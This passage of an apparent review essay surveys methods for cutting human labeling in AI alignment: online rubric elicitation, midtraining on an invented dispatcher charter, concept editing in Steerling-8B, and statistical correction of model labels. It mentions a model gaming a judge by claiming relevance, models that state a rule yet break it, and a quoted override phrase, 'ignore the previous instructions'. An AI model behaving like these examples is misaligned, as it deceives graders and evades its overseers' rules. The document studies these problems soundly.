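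The right list of concepts can also change during training. People write a rubric with certain answers in mind, but training changes the model's answers and rewards any habit that easily satisfies the rubric. For instance, a model may learn to open by claiming that its advice is the most relevant available, which can persuade a model judge that it is. People are unlikely to think of forbidding this habit before they see it.

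OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds criteria as training proceeds. It starts from a human-written rubric for each prompt, in which every criterion has a weight. At each training step it does the following:

1. The current model answers the prompt eight times, and so does an earlier version of the model.
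2. The language model o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria.
3. o3-mini merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current answers on the old and new criteria together, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only the statement that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks. One adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Comparing the two answers can suggest a new criterion that separates them.

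Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric and report gains of up to about 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. These are the results on two general benchmarks:

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
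| Written by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Written by people, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Written by people, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Written by people, plus criteria from pairs (OnlineRubrics) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the win rate didn't rise after correction for length. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to write longer answers, as one would expect from a list that names many things to include and few to leave out. OnlineRubrics improved the length-corrected win rate by only 2.4 points over the human-written rubrics. In a similar comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 38.1 percent against 36.2.

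Rezaei and colleagues also proved a bound on the effect of missing criteria. The difference between the training step a model takes and the one it would take with the complete rubric is at most

S × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria),

where S depends on how strongly the model's output probabilities react to changes in its parameters. The number of graded answers doesn't appear in the formula, so grading more answers with the same rubric doesn't tighten the bound. Adding an important missing criterion does.

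The experiments suggest that a fixed list can become outdated within a single training run, and that adding general criteria in advance doesn't fully replace looking at new answers. They don't measure how long a list lasts, because nobody tracked when the human-written rubrics stopped being useful. Rubrics are easier to update than concept bottlenecks, because a new criterion takes one sentence, while a new concept in a bottleneck needs its own labels and further training.

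The new criteria also required no more human feedback, since o3-mini wrote them. But people had already written roughly 49,000 criteria for the 3,364 training prompts, and human-written rubrics did better than model-written ones on most measures. No person checked whether the new criteria matched what people want, even though the smaller Qwen3-8B had trouble recognizing its own misleading criteria in Kawabata and Sugawara's tests. The benchmark gains suggest that o3-mini's criteria were useful on the whole, but models did the judging on both benchmarks in the table.

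### Describing a rule instead of demonstrating it

If a model could learn a missing rule from a description, correcting an incomplete list would take very little human work. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this with midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents before a model learns to follow instructions. In the paper's invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter. Seven clauses of the charter determine which crew gets a voyage. For example, one requires enough skill for the voyage, and another favors crews that have made fewer voyages that year. Language models wrote memos, blog posts and other documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and the largest models tested were trained on at least 190 million tokens of these documents.

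The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 demonstrations of correct assignments. Five of the clauses determined which crew was correct in these demonstrations. The other two never affected the answer, so a model could get every demonstration right without knowing them. All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents raised adherence to the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B, still far below adherence to the demonstrated clauses.

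Part of even this gain came from worked examples, which appeared in about half of the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a related test with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, they removed all worked examples. The model followed the charter 22 percent of the time without the documents, 37 percent with descriptions alone, and 65 percent with the usual mixture. In a separate experiment on an invented programming language, the models became less likely to follow rules that appeared only in the documents as they trained on demonstrations of the other rules.

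Another experiment tested how much the charter documents still help when some demonstrations contradict the charter. At first, the crew that the charter required in each demonstration was also the cheapest, so the demonstrations were consistent with either following the charter or saving money. GLM-4.5-Air, which had trained on the charter documents, followed the charter in 90 percent of new cases where the two goals conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. Rule-following fell to 13 percent, or to 17 percent when the model had trained on a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million.

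One model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and another only 13 percent, but they gave similar answers when the researchers asked about it. Both models' answers correctly stated the clauses and expressed a preference for following rules over maximizing profit. A developer therefore can't confirm that a description has worked by asking the model to explain the rule.

A small number of demonstrations can also do about as much as the documents. The table gives the share of conflicting cases in which each model followed the charter:

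| Training | GLM-4.5-Air (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No charter documents, ambiguous demonstrations only | 37 | 43 |
| Charter documents, ambiguous demonstrations only | 90 | 75 |
| No charter documents, 164 demonstrations that favor the charter | 77 | 85 |
| Charter documents and the 164 demonstrations | 92 | 91 |

In this setting, 190 million tokens of documents had somewhat more effect than 164 clear demonstrations for one model and somewhat less for the other. Both the documents, which were written by a language model, and the 164 one-line assignments take little human time. A description would save more time where demonstrations are slow or impossible to produce, as with situations that have not yet arisen. But the results for the two undemonstrated clauses suggest that descriptions are less reliable in those cases.

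Baines and colleagues tested only a few model families, trained most versions once, and relied mainly on one invented task much simpler than real alignment problems. They built their procedure from public descriptions of midtraining and expect leading AI companies to have more effective methods.

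## Whether editing one concept can replace many corrective examples

The models Baines and colleagues trained could state a rule correctly and still break it. Supporters of concept structure hope to avoid this problem by editing concepts, which changes the quantities a model computes with instead of telling it what to do.

If the output depends on named concepts, a person who finds a fault can change the responsible concept directly, without collecting examples of the right behavior and retraining. Take a language model that gives each possible next token the score

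score = Σ (activation of concept i × effect of concept i on the token) + unnamed part,

where a higher score makes the token more likely. Suppose a word has a probability of 50 percent and one concept contributes 2 points to its score (invented numbers). Setting that concept's activation to zero divides the odds of the word by e², or about 7.4, and its probability falls to 12 percent. The edit works immediately and needs no new labels.

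### One answer or every answer

Correcting answers one at a time, for example by lowering one answer's truthfulness score, saves few labels. Unless the system also learns from the edits, a thousand faulty answers need a thousand edits, about as many as rewriting the answers would take. Changing how the system scores every answer, for example by setting the weight of length to zero, can save far more, because one edit applies to all thousand answers, including those nobody has read.

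Editing a concept across all answers also changes those in which it did no harm. Suppose a concept is active in 1,000 answers and causes a fault in 200 of them. Suppressing it everywhere may fix those 200, but it alters the other 800 too. Corrective examples could teach the model to tell the two groups apart, which suppressing the concept everywhere can't do. An edit is most likely to replace examples when the concept is unwanted in almost every answer where it appears.

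In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) demonstrates concept suppression on a question from a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit. The aim is to stop the model from mentioning landlord-tenant law. That might suit a company that must not give legal advice, but most people who ask this question need to know what the law says.

### How Steerling-8B gets its concepts

The model in Nguyen's demonstration is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. Its concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores tokens. Guide Labs trains this layer during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so the text itself needs concept labels. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report of June 2026, describes how language models supplied them:

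1. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The Mistral model named the groups.
3. Guide Labs trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the passages to recognize the concepts, then used it to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

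The finished list has 33,732 supervised concepts. About 33,600 are topics, 80 are tones, 38 are references to demographic groups, and 8 are categories relevant to alignment.

People only checked samples. In one study, nine annotators tried to name 100 concepts from lists of typical words, and eight annotators later rated how well different names fitted 34 of them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This largely answers the objection that concept labels take too much human time, at least for topics. But the labels are less reliable than the names. When a model judge rated relevance, the labels from the third step averaged 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the original tags.

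A list made mostly of topics also limits which faults a person can correct by editing concepts. Giving dangerous advice about chemistry is a way of using a topic, and suppressing the whole topic to prevent it would also affect help with a student's homework. Only 8 of the 33,732 concepts directly concern alignment.

Steerling-8B also learns 101,196 unlabeled concepts and has a residual channel for information that none of its concepts capture. When Guide Labs released the model in February, it reported that the concept layer supplies over 84 percent of the contributions to token scores. This figure combines labeled and unlabeled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output people can control through the labeled ones. As with the unnamed channels in smaller concept models, information about a suppressed concept may survive elsewhere in the model. Guide Labs penalizes overlap between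 the labeled and unlabeled parts during training, but the penalty covers only linear relationships.

### The test on harmful prompts

The main evidence that editing can replace examples comes from Guide Labs' post *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026). The company sampled prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, in categories such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The unedited model gave harmful responses to 80 percent of them. Editing its concepts lowered the rate to 29 percent, which Guide Labs says is a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples produces.

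The drop is large, and the edits needed no training examples. But the comparison with fine-tuning is weak because the fine-tuned model was a Llama 8B base model rather than Steerling-8B. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Two base models can differ in how often they answer harmful prompts and how well they learn from corrections, so a fair comparison would fine-tune Steerling-8B.

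Even a fair comparison at 10,000 examples would not show that the edit replaces 10,000 examples. If fine-tuning on 500 examples had also reduced harmful responses to 29 percent, the edit would have replaced only 500. Guide Labs reports results for only one amount of training data, so the number of examples needed for this reduction is unknown. Other results suggest the number could be far below 10,000, at least for simple changes. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, 164 clear demonstrations roughly doubled rule-following in both models.

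Guide Labs used two kinds of edit. One suppresses the concepts that are active during a harmful response. The other records the whole concept pattern of the refusal "I cannot help with that" and imposes it while the model answers a harmful prompt. The post gives one figure for both kinds together, so the effect of suppression alone is unclear.

Copying a refusal is closer to switching the model to a prepared answer than to correcting the concept behind a fault. If a developer did this for every prompt, the model would refuse harmless requests too. The developer would therefore need a filter to recognize harmful prompts, and building one may take many labels. The test didn't need a filter because the experimenters used only prompts from harmful categories.

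The post doesn't report how often the edited model refuses harmless requests, which could matter more than the drop in harmful responses from 80 to 29 percent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The edits would prevent 51 harmful responses, but if they also made the model refuse 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless requests, it would wrongly refuse 495. The post also doesn't give the number of test prompts. With 100 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval around 29 percent would run from about 20 to 38 percent, still well below 80.

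### A concept edit or a sentence in the prompt

The steering tests in the June technical report instead measure whether the model can add a concept to its text. Steering strengthens or weakens a concept by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, Guide Labs compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A model judge scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.

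| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but its text was so much worse that prompting had the better overall score. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. In Nguyen's earlier test on 100 concepts, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but also reduced text quality by 16 percent.

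Guide Labs attributes the poor response to the model never being exposed to injected concepts during pretraining. The pretraining labels also identified only the passage in which a concept occurs, not the words that express it. The company therefore trained the model further on about 400 million tokens, each tagged with its own concepts, to make it respond to injected ones. This raised the overall score to 1.148, almost equal to the 1.156 for prompting before that training. Although the model had concepts built in from the start, making them easy to edit required another large set of labels.

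If the goal is to save labels, prompting is the harder baseline for concept editing to beat, because an instruction takes one sentence and no examples. The broadest independent comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested ways of making two Gemma models work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer examined. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features, which had also brought little benefit as probes, were not competitive.

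In this comparison, Wu and colleagues prepared 144 examples per concept, half of which showed the concept, and full fine-tuning used only those 72. GPT-4o mini wrote them for less than a cent in total. Since they took no human time, replacing them with an edit would save no human feedback. But getting a model to mention a bridge is easier than teaching it which requests to refuse, so a safety change may need more examples.

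Steering has looked better in later work. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that autoencoder features had done badly in *AxBench* partly because of how researchers had chosen and named them. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on at least 50 Stack Exchange posts. With features chosen this way, steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

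This is good evidence that some features can control a model's output, but the method still relies on human labels, in the form of tags that users had supplied for other reasons. Jørgensen and Hansen also removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches in each collection of posts. A developer who needs to fix a particular fault can't choose whichever concepts steer best.

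The strength of an edit also needs tuning. For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and GPT-4o rated the 400 responses. If people rated them instead, tuning one edit would take 400 human ratings, more than the 72 examples used for fine-tuning.

They also point out that comparing steering with prompting may be unfair, because developers used human feedback to train these models to follow instructions, and a count of new labels leaves that feedback out. The objection is partly valid for *AxBench*, but it can't explain the result for Steerling-8B, because that model was still a base model when prompting got the better overall score.

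The case for steering is stronger when someone is trying to get around the rules. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained edits on 72 pairs of answers per concept, one with the concept and one without. Training favored the answer with the concept when the edit was meant to strengthen the concept, and the other answer when it was meant to remove it. This narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the goal was to suppress a concept, the edits also withstood adversarial prompts that defeated written instructions, since a user can't switch off an edit inside the model by writing "ignore the previous instructions". For a safety rule, that may be worth some loss of quality. But these edits were trained on examples, so the experiment supports steering as a form of control more than as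 a way to avoid collecting data.

### Edits that change something else

Suppressing a concept can promote unrelated words. In Steerling-8B, each concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. If a concept adds 3 points to "publisher" and takes 2 from "problem" (invented numbers), removing it lowers "publisher" by 3 but raises "problem" by 2. Guide Labs found this effect with a concept for academic and commercial publishing: suppressing it made words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The company now subtracts only positive contributions,

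new score = old score − s × max(0, a),

where a is the concept's effect on the token and s is the strength of the suppression. In the example with s = 1, "publisher" still loses 3 points and "problem" stays where it was. This fixes the unwanted promotion, but it lowers "publisher" in every context, including those where the word is appropriate.

The formula describes only the last step of the computation. When Guide Labs steers the model, it also adds the concept's direction to the internal activity of earlier layers, where the effect is harder to predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which studies ordinary language models, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model toward four different tasks depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found two directions that each steer toward their own task, but toward a third, unrelated one when added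 together.

Hewitt built these directions to behave this way, so his experiments don't show that the named concepts in Steerling-8B do the same. They do show that a direction's effect can change with its strength, and that two edits that work separately may fail together. A developer who keeps ten edits in place has 45 pairs that could interact. Corrective examples can have side effects too, but fine-tuning on all of them at once at least produces a single model to test.

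### Finding the concept and checking the result

People who edit a concept still have to notice the fault, find the concept behind it and check what the change did. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, walk through all three steps in a chat product built on Steerling-8B. They ask for a description of a computer scientist, notice that the answer assumes a man, and suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". The next answer is gender-neutral, and they conclude that one can be more confident using the chatbot to support hiring.

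The edit required no corrective examples, but one neutral description is weak evidence about how the model would behave in hiring. It might still rank a woman's application below an otherwise identical one from a man. The edit might also make the model worse at writing about jobs, because it suppresses words for people's roles. To check for both problems, someone would have to compare how the model ranks many pairs of applications that differ only in gender, and read its ordinary answers about work.

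Finding the concept to edit is easier in Steerling-8B than in an opaque model because the program can list the concepts that contributed most to a passage. After the further training, each token draws on at most 32 named concepts and up to 128 unlabeled ones. The list doesn't always make clear which concept is responsible. For an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the technical report shows five concepts with contributions between 0.006 and 0.017, among them "Risk and Danger" and "Second-Person Address". A person who disliked the advice would have to guess which one to change, or try several.

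Checking the edit takes the most human judgments. If a developer reads 300 responses to harmless requests and finds no wrong refusals, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Reading another 300 responses to harmful prompts brings the total to 600 judgments, and a second attempt at the edit requires a new round. Fine-tuning requires the same checks, so an edit saves only the work of producing the training examples, and each failed attempt reduces that saving.

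## How to spend the limited time of expert annotators

When an edit or a new round of training affects medical or legal answers, most people can't tell whether the result is right, so doctors and lawyers have to check it. Such work can take many experts. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. They wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites the project as an example of how severe the cost of expert-written criteria can be.

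In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report that twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 real and invented medical encounters, to grade the notes that an AI system called Hyperscribe adds to patients' records. The work took 919 hours over five months, or 17.7 minutes for each rubric that passed a validity test. At $100 an hour, that is $29.50 per rubric and about $92,000 in total, less than a fifth of the $500,000 labeling contract that Lambert mentions. Time was probably a tighter limit than money, since the clinicians gave an average of 46 hours each, or about two hours a week. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, similarly explains that expert datasets stay small because each task is slow and such professionals are hard to recruit.

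Lawyers cost more per task. *LexRubric* (2026) contains 12,337 criteria for 649 legal tasks. Three experts worked on each task in turn, and each expert was paid $44.10 to $73.50 per task. The total is $132 to $221 per task, or roughly $7 to $12 per criterion, including a reference answer. Expert tasks also tend to need longer rubrics. In the data that Rezaei and colleagues used for OnlineRubrics, science tasks written by experts have 18.0 criteria on average, compared with 10.4 for everyday requests.

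### What an hour of expert time buys

The first two rows of this table use the lawyers' timings in *JudgmentBench*, and the third uses the clinicians'. The last row assumes that checking one yes-or-no property takes a fifth as long as a comparison, the ratio researchers once measured in text classification.

| Work | Time for each | Amount per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two legal answers | 1.9 minutes | 32 preference labels |
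| Scoring a legal answer against a rubric | 4.7 minutes | 13 scored answers |
| Writing a rubric for one clinical case | 17.7 minutes | 3.4 rubrics with about 17 criteria |
| Labeling one concept, or checking a model's label | 23 seconds (assumed) | About 160 labels |

Written criteria take a lot of expert time up front, but a model can apply them repeatedly. Each clinician's rubric was used to grade ten notes from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, so the 17.7 minutes spent writing it came to about 15 seconds per graded note, and grading further versions would lower that figure. A preference label applies to one pair of answers and helps with later answers only through a reward model trained on it.

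But each of these rubrics covers only one case, so writing them for 5,000 medical questions would take almost 1,500 hours at the same speed. Criteria that apply to many cases save more expert time. *ClinConsensus* (2026) grades each medical case on 30 yes-or-no criteria and keeps a bank of 73 general ones, on matters such as safety and communication, so experts write only the criteria specific to the case. Like the concepts in a bottleneck model, the general criteria mean the same thing for every answer.

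Experts also need a way to check whether their written criteria match their judgment. Before writing a rubric, each clinician in the Hyperscribe study picked the best and worst of three to five notes. A rubric passed only if a model that applied it three times always scored the best note above the worst. Only about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. A few preference labels can therefore be worth collecting even when most of the feedback is written criteria, because they reveal criteria that don't reproduce the expert's judgment.

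### What a model can take over

Models can already do much of the grading. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each physician-written criterion, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) summarizes a test of this grader on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes, and ranked in the top half of physicians in six.

Physicians often disagree, so matching their rate of agreement with each other is a lower standard than it sounds. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of physicians independently judge whether answers met 911 criteria, and the pairs agreed on 75.6 percent. A model that agrees with physicians as often can replace one of them as a grader, but its verdict on a disputed criterion is no more final than that physician's.

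Models have been worse at deciding what the criteria should be. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write criteria for 1,147 requests without seeing the answers. Many requests had unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. Model judges picked the better answer about 58 percent of the time when they wrote their own criteria, and their accuracy rose by 27 percentage points when they used the human criteria. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Newer models may also write better criteria than the ones they tested.

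*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) improves model-written rubrics without human labels. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one that best separates the answers of a stronger model, such as GPT-6, from those of a weaker one, such as GPT-4. It then adds missing criteria and deletes those that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one. Scores from the final rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9 percent better than the best rival method's scores did. But the method would also delete a criterion that exposed a real fault more common in stronger models, such as persuasive errors. Tkachenko and colleagues still call expert rubrics the gold standard, and they need them to measure how well the method works.

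In the Hyperscribe study, the language model o3 wrote one rubric for each case, at about two cents per rubric. Shah and colleagues compared how the rubrics ranked the ten notes for a case, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with o3's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics (0.42 to 0.46) at least as much as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

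Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better model rubrics. But o3 apparently wrote its rubrics only once, so the change must have come from the notes. Most of the later notes scored close to the maximum, so any rubric would have had little room to separate them. The result supports using model-written rubrics for routine checks on a system that already works well, but it is weaker evidence for using them on systems that still make serious mistakes. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

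Experts can also let a model write the first draft. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, with GPT-5.5 proposing changes such as replacing a foreign emergency number with 119. Specialists accepted the model's version of 80.7 percent of the criteria, kept a plain translation of 14.5 percent and rewrote 4.4 percent. Two other physicians, who didn't know who had written what, approved 93.6 percent of the result unchanged. Every case still needed three physicians, even though the model started from criteria that other physicians had written. Physicians were needed most to restructure criteria and to decide how many points each one should be worth.

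Experts seem to agree more easily on criteria than on verdicts. For *PRBench* (2025), a test in law and finance, independent experts accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria that others had written, compared with the 75.6 percent agreement on verdicts in Japan. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because approving a sensible criterion is easier than applying it. They still favor having experts write the criteria and a model do most of the grading. Non-experts can judge properties that need no training, such as whether a medical note repeats itself, but not whether the treatment it describes is right.

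### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

If a model does most of the grading, a small number of expert labels can measure and remove its average error. Suppose a model has labeled many thousands of answers for whether they mention a drug's main side effect, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An expert then labels a random 100 of them. The corrected rate is

(average model label on all answers) + (average of expert label − model label on the checked answers).

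Suppose the model labels 56 percent of all answers "yes". Among the 100 answers the expert checked, the model labels eight "yes" that the expert labels "no", and two "no" that the expert labels "yes". The expert's "yes" rate on those 100 answers is therefore 6 percentage points lower than the model's, so the corrected rate for all answers is 56 − 6 = 50 percent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

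The correction also makes the estimate more precise. With a true rate near one half, 100 expert labels alone give a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. With the correction, the expert labels only have to estimate the difference, which is zero wherever the expert and the model agree. If they disagree on 10 percent of items, with errors balanced in both directions, the variance of the difference is 0.10 and the standard error falls to √(0.10/100), or about 0.032. Without the model, that precision would take 250 expert labels. The gain depends heavily on how often the two disagree:

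| Disagreement between model and expert | Standard error with 100 checks | Expert labels needed without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.014 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 0.032 | 250 |
| 25% | 0.050 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.063 | 63 |

The Japanese physicians disagreed with each other on 24.4 percent of verdicts. If a model disagreed with an expert that often, 100 checks would be worth only about 102 expert labels. Giving each model label half weight in both parts of the formula would raise this to about 135. Rare properties are even harder to estimate. If 2 percent of answers are dangerous, the correction adds no precision even when the model agrees with the expert on 98 percent of answers.

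The expert must check a random sample, because an active learner would send the items the model is least certain about, and the average difference on those items would exaggerate the model's errors. Those items may be the best for training, so a developer who wants to train on them and also measure error accurately needs either a separate random sample or a record of each item's chance of selection, with the items weighted accordingly.

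A concept-based reward model can use this correction for each concept separately. At 23 seconds per check, 100 checks on each of ten concepts would take a little over six hours and show which concepts the model judges badly, but not which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

### Training on corrected labels

Training needs more than a corrected average, because every pair of answers affects what the model learns. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, published in February, apply the same idea to the training loss:

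corrected loss = (average loss with model labels on all pairs) − (average of loss with model label − loss with human label on the checked pairs).

If the checked answers came from a different language model, the method reweights them to represent the rest. Xia and colleagues proved a bound in which the error from having n human labels scales with √(ν/n) instead of √(1/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement. At 10 percent disagreement, this has the same effect as ten times as many human labels. The side-effect example gave a factor of only 2.5 because the bound leaves out constants.

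In three experiments, they flipped 40 percent of the preference labels at random to imitate a poor model judge, then restored the true labels on a random 20 percent of pairs. In a fourth, a small Qwen model played the poor judge and a larger one played the human. The table gives the trained models' win rates, with the less random of two settings for summaries and dialogue:

| Task | All labels treated alike (%) | Corrected loss (%) | Only true labels (%) |
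|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue with a small model as judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

Simply mixing a few good labels into many bad ones wastes the good ones. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the 20 percent of pairs with true labels. In the side-effect example, a judge that disagrees with the expert 40 percent of the time makes the estimate worse than the expert labels alone, so the model labels may have contributed little in this comparison too. Random flips also differ from a real judge's errors, which can follow a pattern, such as favoring long answers. The fourth experiment comes closer to such errors, but no person supplied its labels, and the "human" preferences for the film reviews also came from models.

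The same paper's second method, which does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, also beat plain mixing. Giving the human labels extra weight raised its win rate on summaries from 71.7 to 77.6 percent.

### Large cuts reported by companies

In August 2025, Google announced that it could reduce the training data for detecting unsafe advertisements by a factor of up to 10,000. The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes the procedure. A language model labels a large pool of examples, and a program finds clusters where the "violating" and "acceptable" labels overlap. Experts label only those borderline examples, the model trains on their answers, and the cycle repeats.

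In the experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 cheaper labels from crowdworkers, a reduction of roughly 220 to 400 times. The work didn't reduce the number of expert labels, since the old labels came from crowdworkers. The benefit may come from the experts' accuracy as well as from the choice of examples. The procedure didn't use named concepts, which supports the case for better-chosen questions.

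Pinterest relies more on written criteria. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It samples risky and widely seen posts more often and uses weights to correct for this. A language model labels the posts according to written policies, and the company tests the model against a set of trusted labels. The policies define what the model should look for, but they are not concept structure in the strict sense.

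### More information from each judgment

A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. If 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer answer A and the other 40 strongly prefer B, a majority vote favors A, although B may be better on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices alone can't reveal the average strength of preference in such a group, even with unlimited data, but that response times can.

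The method relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. With a threshold of 1, doubling the strength of a preference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the better option only from 98 percent to almost 100, but it halves the average response time. Response time therefore still helps measure the strength of a preference when the choice itself is predictable. The method works even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

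Echenique and colleagues tested the use of response times to estimate preferences on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the estimated preferences was about 4 degrees from the target with response times and between 6 and 7 degrees without them. Response times are easy to record, though the usual preference datasets don't include them. They are harder to interpret when answers are long, because a lawyer who spends five minutes comparing two memos may be undecided or may just be reading. The basic model also assumes that everyone is equally cautious.

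In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) measure strength of preference directly by asking five annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Two people might agree on the better answer to every question but disagree about whether correcting a medical error matters more than improving the style of another answer. Their preference labels would be identical, but the amounts they would pay would differ. No training method could find the best model for each of them from the labels alone.

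The annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. Whitfill and Slocum then had annotators choose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the model the annotator preferred in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on plain preferences.

The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the real judgments. It favored the preferred answer in 51.6 percent of new pairs, against 51.1 percent with plain labels, and won 5.9 percent of Arena-Hard comparisons instead of 3.8. It did better than with plain labels when answers differed in substance, but worse when they differed in style. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest that the amounts would be worth collecting even if doing so cut the data to a tenth. That estimate comes from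 simulated preferences, where a reward model supplied the exact strength of each one. In that simulation, 2,000 training steps did better than 14,000 with plain labels, a measured advantage of about sevenfold rather than tenfold.

### Answers that may not express a preference

All these methods assume that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and a chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, but rated the same request at 0 when it was worded differently.

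Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs in one dataset and 36 percent in another. In the second dataset, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The remaining annotators rated prompts as more harmful, but their consistency doesn't prove they were right, since a person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

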